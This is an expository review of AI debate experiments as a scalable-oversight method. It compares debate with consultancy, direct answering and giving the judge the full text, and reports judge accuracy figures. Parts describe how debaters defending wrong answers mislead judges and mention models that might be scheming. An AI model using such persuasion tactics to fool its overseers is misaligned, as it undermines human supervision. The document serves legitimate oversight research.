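# AI debate when the judge can read the source or has the same information as the debaters

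## Debate experiments and what the judge is allowed to see

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more or can do more than their supervisors. Two models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the arguments and decides which answer is right. Researchers hope to use the judge's verdicts to reward models for winning debates during training, and hope the models will learn to win by telling the truth.

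Such a method is needed because of how developers train models now. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. This works as long as the scorers can tell a good answer from a bad one. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation, on which someone who does not understand the science cannot give useful feedback. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science, whose output even an expert would find very hard to judge directly. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when scorers cannot tell true from false, training only teaches a model to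 sound truthful. Researchers call the search for a solution scalable oversight.

Debate's best-known successes come from experiments where the debaters had read a text the judge could not see. It is much less clear whether debate helps a judge who has the same material as the debaters, and the answer depends a good deal on the baseline used for comparison.

### The debate proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a zero-sum game in which each debater tries only to win. Both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge, who has followed the whole exchange, names a winner. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Where the claim holds, honesty should be the best strategy. Irving and colleagues treat whether it holds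 as an empirical question whose answer could differ between settings.

In an invented example, two debaters argue about a town that loses half its people in one decade and grows by half in the next. Debater A says the population is now the same as at the start, and debater B says it is a quarter smaller. A argues that half left and half came back. B replies that the second half is half of a smaller population, so 1,000 people become 500 and then 750. A then suggests that "grows by half" means half of the original number, or 500 newcomers. B answers that the town would then have doubled in the second decade, and nobody calls doubling "growing by half". The judge sides with B. A judge who had believed A's first argument needed to check only one calculation and one point about wording to correct the mistake.

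The original proposal uses the example of choosing a holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The full case for an answer is a tree of points and counterpoints too large for a person to read. But strong debaters will each steer towards the branch where the other is weakest, so the single path they take is evidence about the whole tree. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where an amateur cannot evaluate a professional's moves but can watch two professionals play and see who wins.

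They also give a mathematical version, in which the judge is an algorithm H that must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, such a judge can decide the class of problems called P. With one adviser who supplies a proof to check, it can decide NP. With two opposing debaters, the judge in effect evaluates a formula of the form

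∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

which reads: there is an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever the opponent replies, there is a further statement, and so on, after which H accepts the answer to question q. If both sides play perfectly and the number of turns may grow polynomially, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

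Counting prime numbers shows how such a weak judge can do this. One debater states how many primes there are below some very large number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and the opponent says which. The first debater then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime.

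Experiments differ from the proposal in two ways that affect how to interpret their results. First, Irving and colleagues let debaters choose their answers, and even agree, whereas experimenters usually assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, to test whether the judge can tell which is right. Second, most experimenters prompt existing models to debate without training them to do it. But Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) note in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that the theory offers guarantees only for debaters that have finished training on the judge's verdicts.

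### Consultancy, direct answering and the full source

If judges in an experiment choose correctly 75% of the time after reading debates, that figure alone is little evidence that the debates helped, because some of the judges may have already known the answer.

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced. A single expert, the consultant, argues for an answer chosen at random to be right or wrong. The judge may ask questions and then decides whether to believe the consultant. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues meant this as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which one person deals with one expert who may be misleading them. They also doubled the consultant's length limits to let each round contain as much argument as a round of debate, so the comparison shows the effect of adding an opponent.

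It is a low bar, though. Write p for the chance that the judge believes a consultant who is right, and r for the chance that the judge believes one who is wrong. Accuracy under consultancy is then

½p + ½(1 − r).

Debate can beat consultancy even when the judge would have done better alone. A judge with p = r = 1 believes every consultant and scores 50%, no matter how well that judge would have done unaided. Another judge might score 80% alone, 65% after consultancy and 75% after debate. Kenton and colleagues found the same ordering on questions without a hidden text, where their strongest judge, which was the same model as the debaters, did better with debate than with consultancy and better still by itself. They describe consultancy as probably a weak baseline for this reason.

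In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed it as a way to get answers from models that might be scheming. Kenton and colleagues approximated it by keeping only the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one the consultant model gave when asked directly. On their text-only questions without an article, the consultant's own choice was right 84% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 84% instead of 50%. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, consider this the cleaner baseline, since the consultant never has to defend an answer it would reject. However, a high score may come from pure deference, and the most important cases for training are those in which the stronger model is wrong and the judge ought to notice. Elasky and colleagues compare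 open consultancy with proposer-critic debate, in which one model proposes an answer and a second, free to agree or disagree, assesses it for the judge.

Direct answering is the baseline for measuring whether debate helps at all. The judge sees the question and the options, with no arguments, and picks an answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) calls this the naive judge and uses it partly to check whether the judge models had already met the test material in training. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison by asking each judge for an answer and a confidence rating before and after the debate. Comparing debate with direct answering cannot explain a gain. The judge may have improved because the debaters supplied a missing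 fact, because they exposed a bad inference, or because any competent explanation would have helped, with or without an opponent. Testing that last possibility also requires consultancy.

"Direct answering" also covers two different tasks. One is choosing between two given answers, where a guess is right half the time. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, it means writing the program or solving the puzzle from scratch instead of judging someone else's attempt. Their closest equivalent to a judge working alone is a judge who sees the problem and the proposed answer but no argument for or against it.

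Where a question rests on a text, experimenters can also give the judge the whole text and no debaters. This is the full-source baseline, and it serves as a ceiling. Khan and colleagues use it to compute the share of the gap that a protocol recovers:

gap recovered = (accuracy with the protocol − unaided accuracy) ÷ (full-source accuracy − unaided accuracy).

If a judge scores 50% unaided, 90% with the text and 74% after debate, debate has recovered 24 of the 40 points gained by reading the text, or 60%. That would make debate useful if the judge couldn't be given the text, but any recovery below 100% means the judge would have scored higher with it. Kenton and colleagues say that strong evidence for debate would be a clear improvement over direct answering without the text and, beyond that, a score that matches the full-source baseline.

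### Four designs

Experimenters have put judges at a disadvantage in two ways. An information gap is a difference in what the judge and debaters have been shown. A capability gap is a difference in what they can do with the same material, which depends on what they already know as well as how well they reason. Hidden-source debate creates an information gap by showing the judge only the passages of a text that the debaters quote. Shared-question debate has no separate text, so any gap is a capability gap.

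Readable-source debate falls between debates that hide the source from the judge and debates that give the judge the same information as the debaters. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), human judges could open the passage for only 90 seconds, so they were limited more by time than by access.

| Design | What the judge lacks | Fair baseline | Example |
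|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden source | The text, apart from quoted passages | Direct answering without the text, to see whether debate helps; the full-source baseline, to see how much is still missing | Michael, Mahdi and colleagues; Khan and colleagues |
| Readable source | Time to read the text properly | Direct answering with the same text and the same time limit | Parrish and colleagues |
| Shared question, stronger debaters | Knowledge or skill that the debaters have | Direct answering by the same judge, prompted as well as possible | Kenton and colleagues; Carro and colleagues |
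| Shared question, identical models | Nothing except the arguments | Direct answering by the same model, prompted as well as possible and given similar computing time | Side experiments by Khan and colleagues |

Khan and colleagues name three regimes that fit this scheme. The source is hidden from the judge in the "information asymmetric" regime. The judge and debaters share the question in the other two, with stronger debaters in the "capability asymmetric" regime and identical models in the "symmetric" regime. None of the three is specific to a readable source. For both shared-question regimes, they recommend using the judge's own accuracy as the baseline, after it has seen a few worked examples or reasoned step by step. For the hidden source, they recommend consultancy, although they also ran direct answering and the full-source baseline, which are much more informative.

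Computing time matters in the bottom row because a debate among copies of one model uses many more model calls than a single answer. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work on a related technique, in which models discuss a problem without a judge. On reasoning tasks, that technique did no better than a majority vote over the same number of separate answers.

### Why experimenters hid the text

In the original theory of debate, the judge sees the whole question and is limited only in computation, so hiding a text from the judge is the experimenters' choice. However, the proposal does allow for questions too big to show anyone, such as a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky. The debaters would then reveal small parts of it.

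Irving and colleagues gave the debaters a source that the judge could not see. Most AI systems in 2018 were weaker than people, so it was hard to arrange a test with a human judge and more capable debaters. Hiding the source from the judge, in their words, replaces "thinks better" with "knows more". In their one experiment, the judge was a small image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9% when two debaters chose them.

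Khan and colleagues hide the source mainly to make an ordinary judge depend on the debaters. They argue that a judge with the same knowledge as the debaters can disregard the transcript and answer from what it already knows. They add that because the missing text is what makes the judge weaker, experimenters can use the best available model as judge. This was useful in 2024, when weaker models were poor at weighing arguments.

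The text usually comes from QuALITY (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading-comprehension dataset built for testing models on long documents. It has 6,737 questions with four options each, on passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Most of the passages are fiction from Project Gutenberg, largely science fiction, and the rest are magazine articles and other non-fiction. Writers read a whole passage before composing questions about it, and two groups of annotators then answered them. One group had no time limit. The other could skim or search the passage for 40 seconds, then had five seconds to answer without it. Questions that most of the timed annotators got wrong went into the HARD subset, which makes up about half of the dataset. The majority vote of new annotators with no time limit was correct on 93.5% of a sample of all questions and 89.1% of the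 HARD ones.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues used only hard questions about the Gutenberg stories in their debates, and cut the four answer options to the right one and the wrong one that careful readers had found most tempting. Khan and colleagues did the same. Fiction suits these debates because general knowledge is little help in answering the questions. In 91% of Michael, Mahdi and colleagues' debates, the judge initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being right. Using models as judges requires more care, because the stories are in the public domain and may well be in the models' training data.

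Michael, Mahdi and colleagues preferred a fully hidden passage to the 90-second version because they suspected that judges who can skim might learn more from the passage than from the debaters, and so pay the debaters little attention. They also thought a hidden passage was closer to a person judging systems far more knowledgeable than themselves. They concede that having access to the passage is a limited kind of expertise, and that the results may not carry over to gaps in reasoning or persuasive skill. Kenton and colleagues call the judge "artificially" limited, since they expect future systems to outdo people in mathematics, logic and creativity as well as in factual knowledge. The limit is plainly artificial when the judge is a model, as in Khan and colleagues' experiments, where the judges read the stories in full for the full-source baseline.

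## Human judges who could read the passage for a short time

Parrish and colleagues ran two experiments in 2022, the first of which used the 90-second version of the task that Michael and colleagues decided against. People wrote and judged the arguments in both, as a first step towards training models to write such arguments. The first experiment was single-turn, so judges saw one argument for each answer. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) then added a written reply to each argument, gave judges more time and let them abstain. Judges in both experiments could open the story themselves, and the arguments did not make them more accurate in either. In the single-turn experiment, judges were helped by a handful of short quotations that showed them where in the story to look.

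### Ninety seconds with the story

The single-turn study used stories of about 5,000 words from a draft of QuALITY. Parrish and colleagues cut each question to two answers, the right one and a wrong one that had fooled at least three of five readers under time pressure or that most readers of the full story had named as the most tempting mistake. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and argued for the answers assigned to them. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long, and the writer attached one to three snippets of up to 250 characters copied from the story. Because wrong answers are harder to defend, writers earned 50 cents each time a judge accepted their argument for a wrong answer and 10 cents for a right one. The released dataset has 2,944 arguments on 112 stories.

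The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers could study the question and the two answers at their own pace, then started a 90-second timer that opened the story. Depending on the condition, they saw the story alone, with snippets for both answers, or with snippets and arguments for both answers. Clicking a snippet scrolled the story to it and highlighted it. When the timer ran out, everything disappeared, and the worker had 30 more seconds to answer. Three workers judged each question in each condition, and nobody judged the same question in two conditions. About a tenth of the tasks were easy attention checks, and the median worker got 89% of these right.

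Workers did best with snippets and no arguments, and worst with the story alone. The order is the same whether a question counts as solved when all three workers got it right or when at least two did. Parrish and colleagues break the percentages down by how they had picked the wrong answer:

| Wrong answer had tempted | Story alone | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
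| Both hurried and full readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Full readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

About half the questions belong in the top row, so overall accuracy must have been about 73% with snippets, 70% or 71% with snippets and arguments, and between 65% and 69% with the story alone. These are all well below the 93.5% that QuALITY's untimed readers reached by majority vote. Those readers chose from four answers instead of two.

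Workers given the story and snippets scored four to ten points higher than workers given the story alone. Adding arguments to the snippets lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 4.6 points, which left those workers one to five points above the story-only group. Because the arguments always came with snippets, that remaining gain does not show that debate helped. Parrish and colleagues interpret the results as no clear effect of the arguments, and do not claim that the arguments did harm.

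Many workers can't have read the arguments closely. The median answering time was 69 seconds with the story alone, 54 with snippets and 57 with snippets and arguments. Two full-length arguments total around 170 words, which take about 40 seconds to read at an ordinary pace, but workers who had them took only three seconds longer than workers who had just the snippets. They must have skimmed or skipped the arguments, or spent less time on the story.

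A survey of the workers supports this. Of the 91 who completed it, 51 said they had used the arguments, 21 said they had ignored them, either from the start or after finding them too misleading, and 19 gave unclear answers. Workers who said they read the snippets were significantly more accurate than those who did not. Reading the arguments made no significant difference, and workers who mistrusted them did neither better nor worse than the rest. Careful people may be both more accurate and more inclined to read snippets, so this is weak evidence that the snippets caused the difference. Still, if carefulness explained it, one would expect workers who read the arguments to be significantly more accurate too, and they were not.

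Workers were also slightly more likely to choose the answer with the longer argument, by 1.2 percentage points for every ten extra words, although arguments for right answers were not longer than arguments for wrong ones. When workers saw arguments, each additional snippet also made them 4.2 points more likely to choose the answer it supported.

### What a snippet does that an argument does not

One of the published questions shows why a snippet could be more useful than the argument attached to it. In *Spaceman on a Spree* (Reynolds, 1963), a space pilot named Si Pond retires and goes out to celebrate. The question is what showed Si's humility. The right answer is that he did not realise he would count as a celebrity in the Kudos Room, a fashionable hotel bar. The wrong answer is his "quaint behavior" at the banquet where he received a gold watch.

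The writer defending the banquet argued that Si cared nothing for symbols of prestige and wanted only enough money for life's necessities. One of this writer's snippets is part of a sentence in which Si would have preferred "something a bit more tangible in the way of reward". A judge who clicks on the snippet can see the rest of the sentence, where the reward is a few extra shares for his portfolio. Without that detail, Si seems to have plain tastes. A little further on, Si is "grinning inwardly" as he accepts the watch, because his employers can no longer make him fly.

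The writer defending the Kudos Room had the better case but missed the best evidence for it. They describe Si as humbled by the bar, taken aback when a woman there recognises him, and struck by her beauty. The first snippet shows him sipping a drink he used to dream about in space. In the next sentence of the story, he looks around for celebrities and is disappointed to find none, and it does not occur to him that he might be one. Neither writer quoted that line, but a judge who clicked on the snippet would have found it next to the quoted text.

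An argument gives the writer's interpretation, which the judge has to trust or check. A snippet shows the judge which few lines out of 5,000 words are worth reading, and the judge can keep reading past the end of it. Snippets help the judge find information more than reason about it, and they work only because the judge can open the source.

The snippets condition still included part of the debate, because writers on opposite sides chose the quotations and only their commentary was left out. Neither study tested snippets chosen by one side alone or by a neutral reader, so the gain could come from having two opposed advocates search the story or from having anyone search it. Researchers have since tested quotations without arguments on model judges too.

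### Counter-arguments, five minutes and the option to abstain

For the two-turn study, Parrish and colleagues kept the original arguments and hired ten new writers to rebut them. Each writer saw both answers with their arguments, replied to one argument, and could add new snippets. The researchers also hired 32 freelancers as new judges, preferring people who had worked as teachers, writers or lawyers, and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. In the pilot, these 16 took a median of 117 seconds to answer with the story open, so most of them had time to spare under the main experiment's limit of five minutes per judgment.

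Each judge answered every question twice, once after the opening arguments and again after the replies. In the comparison condition, judges had the story and the snippets but no arguments. Judges answered on a seven-point slider whose midpoint meant abstaining. At first, abstaining earned 15 cents, a fully confident right answer earned 60 cents and a fully confident wrong one cost 60 cents, so abstaining was the better choice for anyone less than 60% sure. Judges were more confident than the researchers had expected, so the researchers raised that threshold to 75% by changing the payments, and told judges that it was far better to abstain than to be wrong.

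The last column below leaves out abstentions and gives the share of right answers among the rest.

| Incentive to abstain | Judgment | Arguments | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | First | No | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81.4% |
| Weak | First | Yes | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78.1% |
| Weak | Second | No | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81.0% |
| Weak | Second | Yes | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 77.7% |
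| Strong | First | No | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82.2% |
| Strong | First | Yes | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82.0% |
| Strong | Second | No | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83.0% |
| Strong | Second | Yes | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 82.9% |

After excluding abstentions, Parrish and colleagues found no significant effect of the arguments, the second judgment or the incentive, and no interaction between them.

Abstentions make these figures hard to compare. The share of right answers fell by about ten points under the stronger incentive because judges abstained on questions they would previously have guessed at, not because they had become worse at the task. Counting abstentions as mistakes therefore penalizes the caution that the payments were meant to encourage. Excluding them is also a problem, because judges choose which questions to skip, and judges with arguments may skip different questions from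 judges without them. A compromise is to give each abstention half a point, as if the judge had tossed a coin. On the first judgment, judges with arguments then score 76.2% against 78.8% for judges without them under weak incentives, and 73.7% against 74.8% under strong ones. Judges with arguments do not score higher under any of the three methods. Their only advantage is that they gave slightly fewer wrong answers under strong incentives, 13.3% against 13.7%, but they also abstained more often.

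The replies made little difference either. Under strong incentives, the share of right answers rose between the first and second judgments by 4.1 points for judges who read the replies and by 3.4 points for judges who took a second look without them. Under weak incentives, it fell by 0.6 points with the replies and did not change without them.

Some replies contained good evidence. In *The Snare* (Smith, 1956), an automated alien ship carries off four people from the Moon, and judges had to decide whether it wanted to deliver them unharmed to its master or to bounty hunters. The reply arguing for the bounty hunters quoted "The end of the line" as a sign of a trap, but in the story a passenger says this on reaching the end of a corridor. The opposing reply quoted the ship's own explanation that its masters "merely wish to question and examine" the passengers. That nearly settles the question,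 but a judge would have learned as much from the quotation alone.

With only 16 judges, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Judging by the degrees of freedom in one reported test, that analysis apparently included only 13 of them. If each of the 13 judged 100 questions with arguments and 100 without, and got about 75% right, chance alone would make the difference between a judge's two scores vary with a standard deviation of about six points. A test on 13 such differences would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about five points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. It could therefore have missed an effect as large as the smallest gain from snippets in the single-turn study. A large benefit from arguments is still unlikely, because under weak incentives judges scored two points lower with arguments than without. On the same assumptions, that result is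 consistent with anything from a loss of about six points to a gain of about two.

### Why the arguments may have failed

In the single-turn study, the two arguments were independent, and nobody pointed out the flaws in either. Parrish and colleagues thought this might be why the arguments misled some workers more than they helped. The two-turn study ruled out at least the simplest form of this explanation. In a sample of the replies, 90% of those defending right answers and 85% of those defending wrong ones clearly responded to the opposing argument, but judges still did not measurably benefit.

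But the opening arguments were reused from a setup in which judges never saw a reply, so their writers had no reason to avoid claims that an opponent could expose. Debate should discourage false claims as well as correct them, and adding replies afterwards can only test whether it corrects them. Michael and colleagues similarly object that the exchange ended after one refutation, so nobody had to defend an argument against continuing criticism.

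Shortage of time explains little. In a pilot for the single-turn study, 55 workers judged with limits of 60, 90 or 120 seconds, and their accuracy barely changed. What improvement there was came mostly when they had the story alone. In the main experiment most workers answered before the timer ran out, and slower workers were no more accurate than faster ones. The five-minute limit then gave judges ample time for the arguments, though not for the whole story. The extra minutes may also have made the arguments less necessary, by letting judges find more of the evidence themselves. This fits Michael and colleagues' reason for hiding the passage altogether. (They describe both studies as using a 90-second limit, which is true only of the single-turn one.)

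Both studies included misleading arguments, as any debate of this kind must, because one side always defends a wrong answer. The writers defended wrong answers well. The researchers rated a sample of arguments out of ten for how close each came to the best one available, and opening arguments averaged 7.5 for right answers and 7.2 for wrong ones. Replies averaged 7.9 and 7.1. The payments may have made the problem worse, because writers earned 75 cents for a reply that persuaded a judge to choose a wrong answer, but only 20 cents for one that persuaded a judge to choose the right answer. Under weak incentives to abstain, judges who saw arguments gave wrong answers 20.4% of the time on the first judgment, compared with 17.1% for judges who didn't. This is what one would expect if the arguments misled people, but the difference was not significant and disappeared when judges had more reason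 to be careful.

Judges in these studies also couldn't question the writers. Michael and colleagues later let judges ask questions and decide when to end the debate, hid the story from them, and found that debate beat consultancy. Since they made these changes together, their result does not show which one mattered. They also had no condition in which judges saw only the quotations, so much of the help judges got may have come from the quotations there as well.

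The type of question may matter too. When one answer was plainly right, the writer defending it could cite facts from the story, while the other writer had to quote lines out of context or lie. The two cases were more evenly matched on questions about something like a story's mood, where both answers were partly defensible. Parrish and colleagues suspect that these questions of interpretation make reading comprehension especially hard to debate, and they think debate might still help with highly technical tasks.

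## How debate compares with giving the judge the whole text

Debate does better when the judge cannot open the story at all, unlike the judges in Parrish and colleagues' studies, who could. Michael describes the hope that such a judge will be as accurate as an expert who has read the story.

Michael and colleagues tested debate with human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 argued instead, judges were right in 78% and 80%, too close to tell apart. No judges were given the full stories, so the researchers estimated the ceiling on accuracy by asking the debaters, who had read them, whether the official answers were correct. The debaters found 10% of the answers arguable and another 3% wrong, which puts the ceiling at about 92.5%. Since most judges started near 50%, human debate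 recovered roughly 34 of the 42.5 points available, or 80%, while human consultancy recovered 56%.

### The share of the gap that debate recovers

Khan and colleagues measured how accurate their model judges were both without the story and with all of it. In the debates, GPT-4-Turbo, a later OpenAI model, argued both sides for three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument. It wrote 16 drafts for each turn, and another copy of the model, which had not seen the story, picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. A program checked every quotation against the story and labelled it verified or unverified, and judges were told to trust only verified ones. GPT-4-Turbo was also the strongest model judge, and in that role it had the same abilities as the debaters and lacked only the story.

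| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% | 54% | 75.6% | 92.5% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% (borrowed from another study) |

The model's unaided score is no better than guessing, so it can't have been relying on memories of the stories from its training. For debate, the formula gives

gap recovered = (75.6 − 48) ÷ (92.5 − 48) = 27.6 ÷ 44.5 ≈ 0.62.

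Debate therefore closed 62% of the gap, and consultancy 13%. Khan and colleagues found that debate closed 60% on their set of 400 questions. The remaining gap looks larger when measured in errors. The model judge was wrong about 24% of the time after a debate and 7.5% of the time when it had the story, so it made about three times as many errors with debate.

Human judges did better than the models with either protocol, but debate raised accuracy by about the same amount for both, 28 points for humans and 27.6 for models. The human judges were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters after each round or only read the finished transcript. This makes it less likely that Parrish and colleagues' judges failed to benefit from arguments because they couldn't ask questions.

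### A loose ceiling for human readers

Khan and colleagues did not give any of their human judges the full text. They took their 89% score for people who read the story from Pang and colleagues, whose readers had a harder task. If 89% is the right comparison, debate recovered 28 of 29 points for the human judges, or 97%, which would make it almost as good as reading the story.

Pang and colleagues got the figure from the HARD questions on a random sample of 20 passages. Individual annotators called questions in the HARD subset answerable and unambiguous only 92.8% of the time. Khan and colleagues kept a question only if every earlier reader without a time limit had answered it correctly and considered it unambiguous. For the human experiments, they also checked each question by hand. Careful readers should make fewer mistakes on questions selected this way.

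Pang and colleagues' readers also chose from four answers, while the debate judges chose from two. Having two options makes a question easier, because someone who would have picked one of the discarded answers gets another chance at the right one, and someone who guesses is right half the time instead of a quarter. However, the 89% is a majority vote of three readers, and a single reader would probably do a little worse.

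Khan and colleagues expect 89% to be a lower bound on accuracy for people with the text. Their other results support this, because judges who had not read the story sometimes exceeded 89%, which should not be possible if that were the most readers could achieve. In one preliminary experiment, judges who had only read debates scored 92%. In the main experiment, combining several judges' answers to the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy after debate to between 95% and 98%.

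The human result therefore depends heavily on which ceiling one assumes:

| Assumed accuracy with the full text | Gap recovered by consultancy | Gap recovered by debate |
|---|---|---|
| 89%, as borrowed | 62% | 97% |
| 92.5%, the estimate by Michael and colleagues for similar questions | 55% | 86% |
| 100% | 45% | 70% |

Even careful readers make occasional mistakes, so the true shares are probably between the figures in the last two rows. The unaided score of 60% is also uncertain, because it comes from a separate experiment with only 24 questions. If people would have scored 50% unaided on the main questions, debate's share in those two rows would rise to 89% and 76%. Changing the ceiling or the unaided score changes the shares for both debate and consultancy, but debate's stays larger because debate scored higher.

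### Quotations without arguments

In the single-turn study of human judges, snippets from the story were more useful than the arguments attached to them. Khan and colleagues found something similar with a model judge that could not read the story. They ran three versions of debate and consultancy, in which GPT-4-Turbo could only quote, only argue, or do both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with the usual mixture, and least accurate with arguments alone. They kept the mixture for their main experiments because it is more natural for people to read.

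A debater's quotations must come from the story, but the claims made about them need not be true. In one published example, the narrator, J.F. Corrigan, meets a man called Gorb who claims to come from another planet. A debater who has to show that Corrigan does not admire Gorb quotes Corrigan as saying "I draw the line at getting bilked myself". The quotation conveys most of the point without commentary. With commentary, a debater on the wrong side can explain away an awkward line or invent a motive for a character, and a judge who has not read the story cannot check. Khan and colleagues found that arguments of any kind made the wrong side more persuasive. Because the judge cannot check, they limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence. Without verification, the debater defending the wrong answer could make up a different story.

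So for this judge, the gain came from seeing parts of the hidden text, and the arguments reduced it. The debaters still mattered, because even when the judge saw only quotations, two opponents who had read the story chose them. Their choices mattered more than the amount of text. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants quoted 5.8% of the story on average and human debaters only 3.5%, yet judges were less accurate after consultancy. Consultants defending a wrong answer left out the lines that would have exposed them. In a debate, the opponent has a strong reason to quote those lines. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence from the consultant. Khan and colleagues found the same problem in 74% of the mistaken consultancies in their human trials.

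Michael and colleagues suggest that the opponent also helps the judge through argument. If a debater makes a claim and the opponent cannot refute it, the judge has some reason to believe it even without a quotation. They think this is why debaters needed to quote less than consultants. This may well be true of human judges, but neither team tested them with quotations alone, and 13 of the 16 who replied to Khan and colleagues' survey said they relied mostly on quotations.

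The model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds of debate. In the first round, the debaters write without seeing each other's arguments. Kenton and colleagues take this as a sign that judges can answer the QuALITY questions straight after the opening statements. If so, debaters gain little on this task by pointing out flaws in the opponent's case, although the theory of debate depends on such rebuttals.

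*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which uses QUALITY to compare ways of improving debaters, also hides the story from the judge. It argues that the judge must then decide solely on the quality of the arguments, which makes the outcome more sensitive to reasoning skill. The results with quotations alone suggest that when debaters can quote, the outcome also depends a good deal on how well they find the right sentence.

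### Where the remaining errors come from

Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all 161 cases in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In 67% of the debates that were judged wrongly, the debater with the right answer chose its quotations badly. Often the story contained a line that plainly proved the answer or disproved the opponent's claim, but the debater never used it. A judge with the whole text can look for such a line without relying on a debater. In 26% of the wrongly judged debates, the answer was hard to prove with quotations, and in 25% the judge misread the debate or missed important evidence. A single debate could have more than one of these faults. Michael and colleagues found the same weakness in human debaters, with the honest side failing to present important evidence in 46% of wrongly judged debates.

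Better debaters should bring the judge's accuracy closer to what it would be with the whole text. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four models with various methods of picking or revising arguments, and rated each by how often it persuaded the judge. The judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. It was less accurate when consultants were more persuasive, because the methods that made them more persuasive helped them most when they were defending wrong answers. The stronger debaters also used more and longer verified quotations, so they may have been persuasive partly because they passed on more of the story.

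The judge can also be improved somewhat. Taking a majority vote over three separate judgments of the same debate raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by four points, and showing the model a few example debates with the right answers raised it by about six. Even if the two gains added up, the judge would still be about seven points short of its score with the full text. Having the debaters write more drafts per turn is unlikely to close the rest of the gap, since their persuasiveness levelled off at 16 drafts.

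The human judges had a fair idea of when they were likely to be right. When they read finished debate transcripts, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they answered 94% of those correctly. Someone with time to read only a few of the stories could use the judges' confidence to decide which to read first.

### Weaker judges given the article

GPT-4-Turbo could read these stories about as well as the debaters could, which may be why it did best with the full text. A weaker judge might learn more from stronger models debating a long article than from reading it. Kenton and colleagues tested this with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, as the debater. The judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small model with open weights, to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

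They used three tasks in which only the debaters could see the article. The first was QuALITY, with the same questions as Khan and colleagues' larger set. The second was BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. The third was a version of GPQA, a collection of very hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics, with an expert's explanation of the correct answer as the article.

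Across the three tasks, every judge was most accurate when given the article without debaters. Debate beat both consultancy and unaided answering for every judge except Gemma 7B, which did no better with debate than unaided. Kenton and colleagues conclude that even a weak model makes better use of the information when it reads it directly than when it gets it through debate or consultancy.

However, two of the tasks favour giving the judge the article. In the GPQA version, the article explains the right answer, so a judge who can follow the explanation needs to do almost no scientific reasoning. BoolQ's articles are short, and the models may have already learned many of the facts in them, so the debaters have less to tell the judge. QuALITY is a fairer test because the judge has to find the answer in a long story, but the results do not show how well a weak judge would do with a much longer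 text.

Open consultancy also did well on these tasks, where Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right answer 88% of the time when it could read the article. Judges were more accurate after open consultancy than after debates in which one debater defended the answer it would have chosen and the other argued against that answer. But when the stronger model had chosen the wrong answer, judges on every type of task were much more likely to notice the mistake after a debate than after open consultancy.

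Model judges working without debaters also have trouble making up for a missing source. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges looked for errors in written answers, with or without the source material. A frontier model without the source did worse than a mid-tier model that had it. The errors contradicted the source but were consistent with the rest of the answer, so a judge could not find them by checking the answer for contradictions. Judges without the source also flagged 73% to 80% of the text in answers that contained no errors, compared with 25% to 57% for judges that had it.

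### Material the judge could not read

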